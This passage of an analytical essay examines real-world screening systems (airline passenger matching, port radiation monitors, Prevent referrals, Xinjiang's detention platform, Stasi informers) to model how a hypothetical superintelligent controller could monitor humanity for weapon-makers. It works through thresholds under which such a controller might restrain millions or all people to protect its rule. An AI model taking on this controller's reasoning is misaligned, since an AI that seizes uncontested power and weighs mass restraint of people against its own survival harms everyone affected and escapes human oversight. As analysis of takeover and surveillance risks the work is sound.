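The group epicenter.works sees the Austrian result as an example of the base-rate fallacy. The software raised tens of thousands of flags, and staff confirmed 51. The group also warns that innocent passengers can face damaging investigations or lose the right to enter a country. But airport staff intervened in only 30 cases by the group's own figures, so the second check cleared nearly everyone before they could have noticed. A German flag is several hundred times as likely to be confirmed as an Austrian one was, although Austria had only just started and the two countries may define a confirmed match differently.

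The manual check works well partly because many errors are simple. According to the European Commission, a typical false match is a passenger who has the same name as someone on a list. A reviewer can often settle that in moments by comparing dates of birth. The German unit had 100 staff for 247,042 cases in 2025, or about 11 cases per person per working day if they had all worked only on reviews.

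Passing this check means only that the passenger actually matches the list or the pattern. Germany's 2025 figures give some idea of what happened afterwards.

| Stage in Germany, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Passengers screened | 176,893,553 |
| Cases flagged by software | 247,042 |
| Cases dismissed by staff | 146,636 |
| Cases passed to border police or customs | 100,406 |
| Measures against people whom officers met and identified as wanted | 12,819 |
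| Of these, measures on arrest notices | 1,556 |

Most of the 12,819 were not arrests. Officers carried out 5,408 targeted checks, established 2,848 people's whereabouts, observed or covertly checked 2,549 and turned back 458. Another 76,204 of the referrals came from searches for objects, and the government has no record of their outcomes.

The German system benefited a good deal from a higher base rate. Officers found 72 wanted people per million passengers, compared with one weapon-maker per million in the running example. More importantly, the police already knew whom they were looking for. Only 4,615 of the German cases, fewer than 2%, came from the patterns meant to find unknown offenders, and the Bundesregierung does not report how many of those cases led to anything. A controller looking for unknown weapon-makers has no list of names, so the overall German success rate is weak evidence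 of its chances.

Some of the follow-ups succeeded. When one flight landed, police arrested a passenger wanted for kidnapping and trying to kill a 17-year-old, and the navigation system in his parked car led them to the victim's body. The European Commission also reports that patterns have led to arrests of people previously unknown to the police. But national authorities chose these examples, and the Commission gives no total. It says that in some countries the authorities who receive the matches seldom report what became of them, citing confidentiality, data protection and unfinished investigations. The staff who design the patterns therefore don't learn which ones work, which is the lack of feedback that the National Research Council committee had warned about.

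In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered whether so many false matches made the system unlawful. *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) states that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be wrong matches. (The Commission's percentages imply 84% for 2018 and 81% for 2019, so the court's figure is slightly too high for 2019.) The judges decided that the false matches made the system less suitable but not unsuitable, because it had identified some dangerous passengers. They wrote that its suitability essentially depends on the second check working properly.

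Like the German court, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that most flags would be wrong. Legal scholars pointed out in Verfassungsblog (2023) that it didn't say how many wrong flags would be too many. According to its press release, *The Court considers that respect for fundamental rights requires that the powers* (2022), however, police units may not use self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. The criteria must also take account of evidence in a passenger's favour.

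### Radiation monitors at American ports

The clearest case of staged screening working as intended involves cargo. After 2001 the United States installed monitors at its borders to detect smuggled radioactive material. The aim was to screen all traffic without slowing it down. *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*, a 2006 review by Congress's audit office, put the daily traffic at about 64,000 containers, 365,000 vehicles and more than 1.1 million people. By 2013 the seaports had 444 monitors and were screening every container at the 22 busiest, according to *United States Customs and Border Protection's Radiation Portal Monitors at Seaports* (2013), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

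Vehicles drive past a large fixed monitor that sounds an alarm if it detects radiation. Many kinds of harmless cargo set it off, including tile and granite, which are slightly radioactive, according to the trade publication CBRNE Central. After an alarm, officers send the vehicle to a second inspection area, where they scan it again and use a handheld instrument to identify the radioactive substance. If the substance is one that granite normally contains, the driver can leave.

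The second stage is useful because of the handheld instrument. A load of granite will set off the first monitor every time it passes through, just as the machinist with odd private jobs kept failing every check. The handheld instrument can clear the granite because it identifies the substance instead of repeating the measurement that caused the alarm.

Some invented error rates show how much a second inspection can reduce the number of containers that specialists have to open. At 64,000 containers a day, a monitor that wrongly sounded for 1% of them would send about 234,000 a year for a second inspection. If that inspection left one in 1,000 of those alarms unexplained, specialists would have to open 234 containers. The owners of the rest would have lost some time, but nobody would have accused them of anything.

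Officials have also improved the first stage. *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, announced new settings that detect threats better and raise far fewer alarms over harmless cargo. The laboratory had installed the monitors, so it was judging its own work. If it is right, the new settings must have made better use of what the monitors measure, because just raising the alarm threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more threats. CBRNE Central reported that ports would need fewer monitors for second inspections, saving $55 million over ten years, and that 70% of the locations with the new settings had become safer because traffic moved better. Machine-learning software has since been added. According to HSToday, border officials told auditors that at least 60 seaport monitors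 had it and that it had reduced harmless alarms at one port.

Ports are unusually easy places to screen. Every container has to pass through a gate, and it can wait there until someone has explained the alarm. The radiation comes from the material itself, so officers don't have to guess what the owner intends. They can also measure how often a monitor misses something by driving a test source past it. A system for identifying terrorists can't be tested this way, because nobody can supply a sample of real terrorists.

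The evidence shows that a second check can deal with many false alarms, but it doesn't show how many real smugglers the monitors would catch, because no American port has announced finding a nuclear weapon this way. A workshop would also be harder to screen than a port, because steel for a pump and steel for a weapon give the same reading on any instrument.

### Three referrals before the Southport attack

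On 29 July 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana killed three girls with a knife at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Police who searched his home afterwards found that he had also made a poison, which makes him a weapon-maker in the sense used here. The authorities had flagged him repeatedly before the attack.

Between December 2019 and April 2021, schools had referred him three times to Prevent, the British programme for people who may be drawn into terrorism. The first referral came after he looked up school shootings on a school computer. Officials closed the case each time. Police had also answered several calls from his home about his behaviour, and social workers and mental health services knew him.

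The government's review of how Prevent handled him, published in February 2025, concluded that officials had closed his case too early because they gave too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology and too little to his interest in violence. All three assessments thus looked for a clear ideology and failed to find one. Because they shared this error, they protected the public little better than a single assessment would have.

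This is easy to see in hindsight, but the officials had many other cases. Prevent received about 6,300 referrals in the year to March 2020 and took on about 700 of those people for specialist support. Nearly all of the rest never attacked anyone. A controller with unlimited follow-up could have kept every case open, which would probably have revealed the poison. But more than three years passed between the last referral and the attack. At five to seven thousand referrals a year, watching everyone from the first referral until the summer of 2024 would have meant following roughly 30,000 people, most of them young, for up to four and a half years. A superintelligent controller could follow that many people, but it would also need a rule for when to stop.

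### Detention in Xinjiang

The police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang came closer to having unlimited manpower. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and sends officers the names of people it marks as suspicious. Most of the people it has affected are Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published internal bulletins that include the results for one week of June 2017 in southern Xinjiang.

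| Southern Xinjiang, one week in June 2017 | Number |
|---|---|
| Residents | about 10 million |
| People the platform marked as suspicious | 24,412 |
| Sent to "education and training" camps | 15,683 |
| Detained on criminal charges | 706 |
| Everyone else on the list | 8,023 |

The authorities in Xinjiang locked up two-thirds of the people on the list. The bulletins called for verification, and one told officials to investigate a group of flagged phone users one by one. But it also told them to send anyone they could not clear of suspicion to a camp for further screening. Under Wald's rule, officials would have checked again before sending the person to a camp.

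The figures don't show how many detainees were true cases, but true cases can't have been common enough to justify detaining so many people. If southern Xinjiang had had as many insurgents per head as Iraq did on General Abizaid's upper figure, there would have been 6,900 of them. Even if the platform had found them all in that one week, they would have made up only 42% of the people detained. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said the authorities had arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices in Xinjiang since 2014. Police therefore sent more people to the camps in one week, in one part of the region, than the government said it had arrested as terrorists in about five years.

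Coercion seems to have replaced much of the verification. Police normally face consequences for a wrongful arrest, which is their main reason to investigate carefully. Here they faced none, and a person in a camp had little chance to prove the software wrong. The mass arrests in Iraq show a similar pattern, though the occupiers there came under outside inspection.

Another reading is that the platform was never mainly a detector of violence. The authorities treated ordinary religious practice and contact with relatives abroad as grounds for suspicion, and they detained many people because they wanted to change their beliefs. On that reading, most of the detentions were not mistakes by the government's standards, and the case shows what a controller may do when it forbids too much. Chinese officials called the leaked bulletins fabricated and described the camps as vocational schools that had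 stopped terrorism.

The government also says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since the campaign began. Even if true, this would not show that the platform could identify attackers. Outside estimates commonly put the number of people held at about a million, roughly one in 12 of the region's Uyghurs. Detaining one in 12 people at random would also catch about one in 12 weapon-makers and frighten many of the others.

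### Two American schools

Newer AI systems have the same trouble with follow-up on a smaller scale. Lawrence, Kansas, used software called Gaggle to monitor what pupils wrote and stored on their school accounts. Over ten months, it alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. The Associated Press found that officials had dismissed almost two-thirds of them, including more than 200 that came from homework. About a third of the alerts were worth someone's attention, a far higher share than in any of the searches for terrorists. The share was higher because the software was looking for signs of distress, bullying and violence, which are common among teenagers.

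In October 2025 an AI system monitoring the cameras at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a 16-year-old's crisp packet for a gun. The district's security staff looked at the images, saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal, who had not heard about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for help. Armed police handcuffed the boy and searched him before they found the crisps.

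The second check had given the right answer within minutes, but the police still acted on the first check. A single controller running the cameras, the review and the police would be much less likely to lose a message between them. But if its reviewers made the same mistake as the camera software, no one outside the system would be able to cancel the alert.

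## What intrusion costs the controller and how many missed threats it can bear

Whether one doubtful camera alert justifies sending armed police to a school depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A reader of Schneier's blog asked the same question about Rudmin's detector. A controller that can put a number on the harm from each mistake can work out how sure of someone's guilt it needs to be before acting.

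### A price for each mistake

Let C be the cost of acting against an innocent person and M the cost of a missed threat, both as the controller counts them. Let p be the probability that a particular person is a weapon-maker, given all the evidence so far. If the controller acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)C, because the person is innocent with probability 1 − p. If it leaves the person alone, the expected cost is pM. Acting is therefore cheaper when pM is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

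p > C / (C + M)

The rule assumes that acting always stops a weapon-maker and has no downside when the person is guilty. If a false alarm and a missed threat are equally bad, the controller acts when guilt is more likely than innocence. If a missed threat is 99 times worse, it acts once the chance of guilt reaches 1%.

If a missed threat is a million times worse than restraining an innocent person, the threshold is one in 1,000,001. That is just below the running example's base rate of one in a million, so a controller with no evidence about anybody should restrain all 8 billion people. The loss from restraining 7,999,992,000 innocent people would be 7,999,992,000 times C, slightly less than the 8 billion times C saved by stopping 8,000 weapon-makers.

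After even one check, the controller can leave alone anyone who passes. In the running example, someone who passes the detector has about one chance in 99 million of being a weapon-maker. If the controller runs four independent checks in a row, the best time to act depends on how much worse a missed threat is than a false alarm.

| How many times worse a missed threat is | When the controller should act | Innocent people it acts against | Weapon-makers missed |
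|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | After the fourth check | about 80 | 315 |
| 100 to 10,000 | After the third | about 8,000 | 238 |
| 10,000 to 1 million | After the second | about 800,000 | 159 |
| 1 million to 99 million | After the first | about 80 million | 80 |
| Over 99 million | At once, against everyone | about 8 billion | 0 |

The boundaries come from comparing neighbouring rows. Acting after the first check instead of the second stops another 79 weapon-makers and affects another 79.2 million innocent people, or about a million for each additional weapon-maker stopped.

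When the stages share errors, the controller has reason to restrain more people. In the earlier example, 800,000 innocent people look suspicious at every stage, so the chance of guilt for those left on the list stays at about 1%. The controller should act against all of them once a missed threat is about 104 times as bad as a mistaken restraint. If 400 weapon-makers also look innocent at every stage, they are hidden among nearly 8 billion people, at a rate of about one in 20 million. A controller that considers a missed threat more than 20 million times as bad as a mistaken restraint should then restrain everyone, even after running every check it has.

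### A controller that does not care about people

For a controller indifferent to human welfare, C counts only what the controller itself gives up to impose the restraint, such as the machines that carry it out. M could be enormous if the controller expects to rule for millions of years and a weapon could end that rule. The ratio of M to C then has no obvious upper limit.

Suppose the controller in the earlier example with three kinds of purchase record has no other evidence and restrains people by taking away their tools.

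| How many times worse a missed threat is | Whom the controller restrains | Innocent people restrained | Weapon-makers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,300 | Nobody | 0 | 8,000 |
| 3,300 to 165,000 | People with the unusual combination of purchases | about 8 million | 5,600 |
| 165,000 to 9 million | Everyone with workshop purchases | about 800 million | 800 |
| Over 9 million | Everyone | about 8 billion | 0 |

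In the third row, the controller has taken the tools of everyone who had a workshop, so it has removed industry after all, one owner at a time. Fewer than one in 100,000 of the people it restrained were making weapons, but false alarms are not a problem for this controller because it no longer cares who is guilty.

Such a controller probably wouldn't have chosen monitoring. Industry keeps people fed, housed and healthy, but that is a reason to leave it in place only if the controller cares about those people or wants something they produce. Indifference could also make the controller more lenient in one respect, since a rifle that can't threaten the controller has an M of zero.

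### A controller that needs people's work

A controller that depends on human labour loses output whenever it detains a worker. World output is about $15,000 per person a year, so a month's detention costs roughly $1,250 in lost work. By the first table, the controller would act only after the third check if a missed threat would do $1 million of damage, after the second if it would do $1 billion, and after the first if it would do $10 billion.

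These figures are based on the assumption that every worker is replaceable. A factory can cope without one machinist for a month, but detaining 80 million people at once would close factories and leave other factories without parts. The cost per person therefore rises with the number detained, and a controller that used the average cost would lock up too many people. It would also have to count the backlash described earlier, and perhaps strikes, since people whose work it needs can refuse to do it.

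The rule also leaves out the harm of watching people whom the controller never acts against. This harm affects everybody, and the best measurements of it come from East Germany.

### Informers in East Germany

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on informers, ordinary citizens who secretly reported on their friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s the Stasi listed about 142,000 informers, or 0.84% of the population, along with 85,000 regular employees. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) investigated whether people from the most heavily watched places were still worse off after Germany reunified in 1990.

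Simply comparing places could mislead, because the Stasi may have put more informers where people were already discontented or where the economy was strong. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. East Germany's government decided nearly everything centrally in Berlin, but the Stasi's district offices chose how heavily to watch their territory, so these counties could be much alike and still have very different numbers of informers.

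Lichter and colleagues compared pairs of such counties. They also replaced each county's actual share of informers with one predicted from the average of the other counties in its district, so that a county's own peculiarities would not bias the result. Their data on individuals came from a survey that first reached East Germans in June 1990. They assigned each person to the county where they lived in 1989 and followed people until 2010, even if they moved.

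The table gives the effect of one standard deviation more informers. That is 14 more per 10,000 residents, compared with an average of 38.

| Outcome after reunification | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
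| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower, or about 5% |

Political interest was lower immediately after reunification, while the effects on income and unemployment became clear only by the mid-1990s. This order fits Lichter and colleagues' preferred explanation, that lost trust later did economic damage. The effects were smaller among the survey respondents' children.

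The results depend heavily on the research design. Across all counties, trust was slightly higher where there were more informers, and the relationship was negative only when comparing border pairs. To support the design, Lichter and colleagues showed that the number of informers did not predict differences between paired counties in turnout, unemployment or self-employment in the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed. The finding on self-employment is the weakest, because it fell just short of statistical significance in two of their stricter tests.

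Allowing for the number of political arrests barely changed the results, which suggests that imprisonment wasn't the main cause of the damage. But observation alone didn't cause it either, because an informer's report could block someone's promotion or keep them out of university, and get the whole family into trouble. A controller that watched people without punishing them for their opinions might do much less harm.

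An income loss of €84 a month is about €1,000 a year, several times the $140 a year that the neck-worn monitor was supposed to cost. If monitoring cost everyone in the world €1,000 a year, the total would be €8 trillion, or €1 billion for each of 8,000 weapon-makers, before the controller had acted against anybody. Nobody knows whether the East German figure applies to monitoring by machines. East Germans learned to distrust one another because any friend might be an informer, and a camera that reports to a machine gives nobody a reason to suspect a friend.

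A controller that fears revolt may see some of this damage as a benefit, because people who distrust strangers find it harder to plan an uprising. Historians cited by Lichter and colleagues say the Stasi's presence kept independent discussion to very small groups. A controller that needs people's work would count the lost income against monitoring, but only one that cared about people for their own sake would give full weight to the lost trust.

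### People who stop doing unusual things

Monitoring can also change what people say and try. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, argue that people censor themselves and conform when they know a system is watching, and that the effect grows when the system is personalized, authority backs it and its rules are unclear. They expect AI to combine all three.

Schneier and Penney's main concern is that a system that caught every offender would make moral change impossible. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Opinion shifted because some people broke the rules and others saw that no great harm followed, and the law changed only after that.

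Their essay argues its case without measurements. A controller that forbade only weapons and ignored everything else would leave people free to experiment with how they live, provided they believed that was its policy, and their belief may matter more than the policy itself. In Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Penney worries about the fear of a permanent digital profile because it affects everyday life as well as particular things people might have said.

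Some evidence suggests that people react this way. In an earlier study, Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the NSA's mass surveillance, even though reading the articles remained legal. The study could not show how many of the people who stayed away would have learned something useful.

The same reaction in workshops would improve the controller's statistics. If half of the chemists with home laboratories gave them up to avoid suspicion, the detector would raise fewer false alarms and seem to have become more accurate. The controller would not see the work those chemists no longer did. This loss could become serious for a controller that left industry in place for its products, since inventors tend to do unusual things, which can draw suspicion.

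### A controller with moral limits

The threshold rule can lead even a controller who cares about innocent people to restrain all of them. Suppose the controller counts a month in detention as a month of life lost. A weapon that kills a million people, each with 40 years left to live, destroys 480 million months of life. The ratio of M to C is then 480 million, and according to the first table the controller should restrain everyone without any checks. For an attack that kills three people, the ratio is 1,440, and the controller should wait for the third check.

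A controller that only adds up harms will therefore sacrifice any number of innocent people if the weapon is terrible enough. A moral limit has to set a standard of proof that doesn't fall as M rises. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes C ten times M and sets the threshold at 10/11, or about 91%.

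If the checks' errors are independent, a controller that followed Blackstone would act after the fourth check, when 99% of its flags are correct. If the checks share errors, the proportion of correct flags never gets near the required 91%, so the controller would never act and all 8,000 weapon-makers would go free. It would then need a better kind of evidence or a milder response. Delaying a delivery for a day does far less harm than detaining someone for a month, so a controller could reasonably delay deliveries on much weaker evidence and keep the 91% standard for taking away someone's freedom.

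### Inspection that reveals only what the inspector needs

The controller could also try to make inspection less harmful. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a 2020 essay, *The Case for Privacy Optimism*, that software can examine private information so that no person has to see it, and can pass on only the fact that matters. Andrew Trask and several co-authors, including Garfinkel, call the general aim structured transparency. An inspector learns only the answer to an agreed question, and the people inspected can verify this.

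One method lets an agency search for suspects through their contacts while protecting innocent people. An arrest can reveal something about people who were not arrested. In an example from Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private*, you have a rare, stigmatized disease, your uncle is a specialist in it, and you have also told your local doctor. If the police arrest both men for fraud related to the disease, your neighbours may work out that you connect them and that you have the disease.

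In *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015) designed a search that limits what outsiders can learn this way. The agency already holds everyone's contact records but doesn't know who is a target. It can find out by investigating a person, but it doesn't have the resources to investigate everybody.

Like the NSA's searches of phone records, the search starts from a known target and works outwards, but it follows a person's contacts only after an investigation confirms that the person is a target. It stops when every remaining contact has turned out to be innocent. This stage needs no special protection, because it always ends with the same group of connected targets, and the method does not guarantee that links between targets stay hidden.

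The agency then has to find a target outside that group. It gives everyone it hasn't investigated a score for closeness to the known targets, such as the number of contacts they share. Ordinarily it would investigate the highest scorers first, but the scores depend on innocent people's contacts, so the order of arrests could reveal those contacts. Kearns and colleagues therefore add a random number to each score before sorting.

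The random numbers come from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its typical size is

Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one innocent person's contacts can change a target's score, and ε sets the strength of the protection. Take any outcome, such as the neighbours guessing that you are ill. The method guarantees that its probability is at most e^ε times what it would have been if you had had completely different contacts. With ε = 0.1, that is an increase of at most about 10.5%.

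If the score is the number of shared contacts, one innocent person can change it by at most 1, so the typical random number is 1/0.1 = 10. If one person shares five contacts with known targets and another shares three, the noise puts them in the wrong order 45% of the time. If the first person shares 50 contacts instead of five, the order is wrong only about 1.5% of the time. The noise therefore hides small differences, which one innocent person could have caused, and mostly preserves large ones. In tests on two large social networks, Kearns and colleagues found almost as many targets with the noise as without it.

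The guarantee weakens with each search. Ten noisy searches with ε = 0.1 can add up to ε = 1, which could make an outcome up to 2.7 times as likely. A controller that searched every day would have to add more noise each time or let the protection run out. The method also assumes that investigations always give the right answer. If an investigation wrongly identified a machinist as a weapon-maker, his name would go on the list. Like any search through contacts, the method is of little use against a weapon-maker who works alone.

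The noise mainly protects innocent people from their neighbours and the public, not from the agency, which has all the records from the start. To protect them from the agency as well, the controller would have to give up direct access to the records and rely on software that released only agreed answers. People could check such software today if a court or a rival institution could enforce the agreement, but a controller with uncontested power could replace the software whenever it liked.

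### The harm of being in someone's power

Some critics would object to the monitoring even if the controller never misused it. Political philosophers in the republican tradition hold that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does. If the controller could close a machinist's workshop at any moment, he would depend on its continued goodwill. On this view, accurate detectors and private inspection can't remove all of C, because part of it comes from the controller's power rather than its mistakes.

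Monitoring lets a superintelligence use its power more selectively by showing it whom to act against. A ruler who can't tell dissidents from anyone else has to leave them alone or punish everybody. A defender could reply that a superintelligence able to defeat every army could close the workshop with or without the cameras, but the cameras would still help it single out particular people.

Critics of Nick Bostrom, who proposed the neck-worn monitor, argue that once a government has a system that can catch people making catastrophic weapons, it can easily use that system against lesser crimes and then against peaceful protest. They add that the people the system was meant to stop would want jobs inside it, where they could do great damage. Bostrom's defenders answer that he was analysing what would protect civilization if a sufficiently dangerous technology became easy to make, and that he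 discussed the danger of despotism himself.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow the idea that free societies survive in a narrow corridor between a state too strong for its citizens to restrain and a state too weak to govern. They warn that AI that matches skilled people could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, by giving the state unprecedented powers of surveillance or by giving private groups the means to defy it. They recommend privacy-protecting technology and human oversight, both of which could help a government that still answers to its citizens. Under an uncontested controller, the balance between state and citizens is already lost, so these warnings apply mainly to people who can still decide whether to create one.

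The astronomer Milan Ćirković adds that tyranny may produce some of the people surveillance is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant fraction of those who would destroy civilization if they could. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He presents the idea as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, not a criticism of them.

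A novel can't show how common such people are. The earlier point about backlash concerned the number of weapon-makers, but if Ćirković is right, oppression could also change what they want. Someone who wants better treatment might settle for a weapon that forces the controller to negotiate, while someone who has come to hate humanity would want the most destructive weapon available. Both C and M would then rise as the controller became harsher.

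### What the missed weapon-makers could do

The four-stage example misses 315 weapon-makers. If each makes a gun, the controller itself is in no danger, but some of the makers may kill people, and a controller that cares about people has to count those deaths. If each makes something that could overthrow the controller, its survival depends on the defences that remain after detection fails, such as guards around power stations and spare copies of important equipment.

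The table shows how likely later defences are to stop every attack if each missed weapon-maker attacks once and the defences stop each attack independently. The first row is for Wald's sequential test with independent errors, and the last is for four checks with a sensitivity of 90%.

| Weapon-makers missed | Defences stop 99% of attacks | Defences stop 99.9% | Defences stop 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
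| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 315 | 4% | 73% | 97% |
| 2,751 | almost never | 6% | 76% |

For a 99% chance of stopping all 315 attackers, the defences could let through no more than one attack in about 31,000. The requirement gets stricter if new attackers appear every year. With 315 a year, defences that stop 99.99% of attacks would have only about a 4% chance of lasting a century without a failure.

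A controller that can survive several successful attacks is much safer. Finnveden and colleagues suggested that an institution could keep copies of everything important in many places. If attackers had to succeed ten times in the same year to bring the controller down, defences that stopped 99% of attacks would have only about a 0.2% chance of failing that year, instead of 96% if one success were enough. This assumes that the attackers act separately. One flaw that let them all through would defeat every copy at once, and a single weapon of some kinds might reach every copy. People are also harder to protect than equipment because they can't be copied.

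Most of the 8,000 weapon-makers would probably be working on less ambitious weapons. Suppose only ten are making weapons that could threaten the controller, and that these ten are as easy to detect as the rest. Four independent checks would have about a 33% chance of missing at least one of them. Wald's test would reduce that to about 0.1%. But if one weapon-maker in 20 looks innocent at every stage, there is a 40% chance that the ten include at least one such person, whom further checks of the same kind won't find. The real chance could be higher, since the most careful lone attackers were among the most dangerous.

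Better defences would also reduce the number of innocent people restrained. If later defences stop a share d of attacks, the controller's expected loss from missing a weapon-maker falls from M to (1 − d)M. Without other defences, a controller that considers a successful attack two million times as bad as restraining an innocent person should act after one check, which means restraining 80 million innocent people (first table). If defences stop 99.9% of attacks, missing a weapon-maker is on average only 2,000 times as bad as restraining an innocent person. The controller can then wait for the third check, and restrains about 8,000 innocent people.
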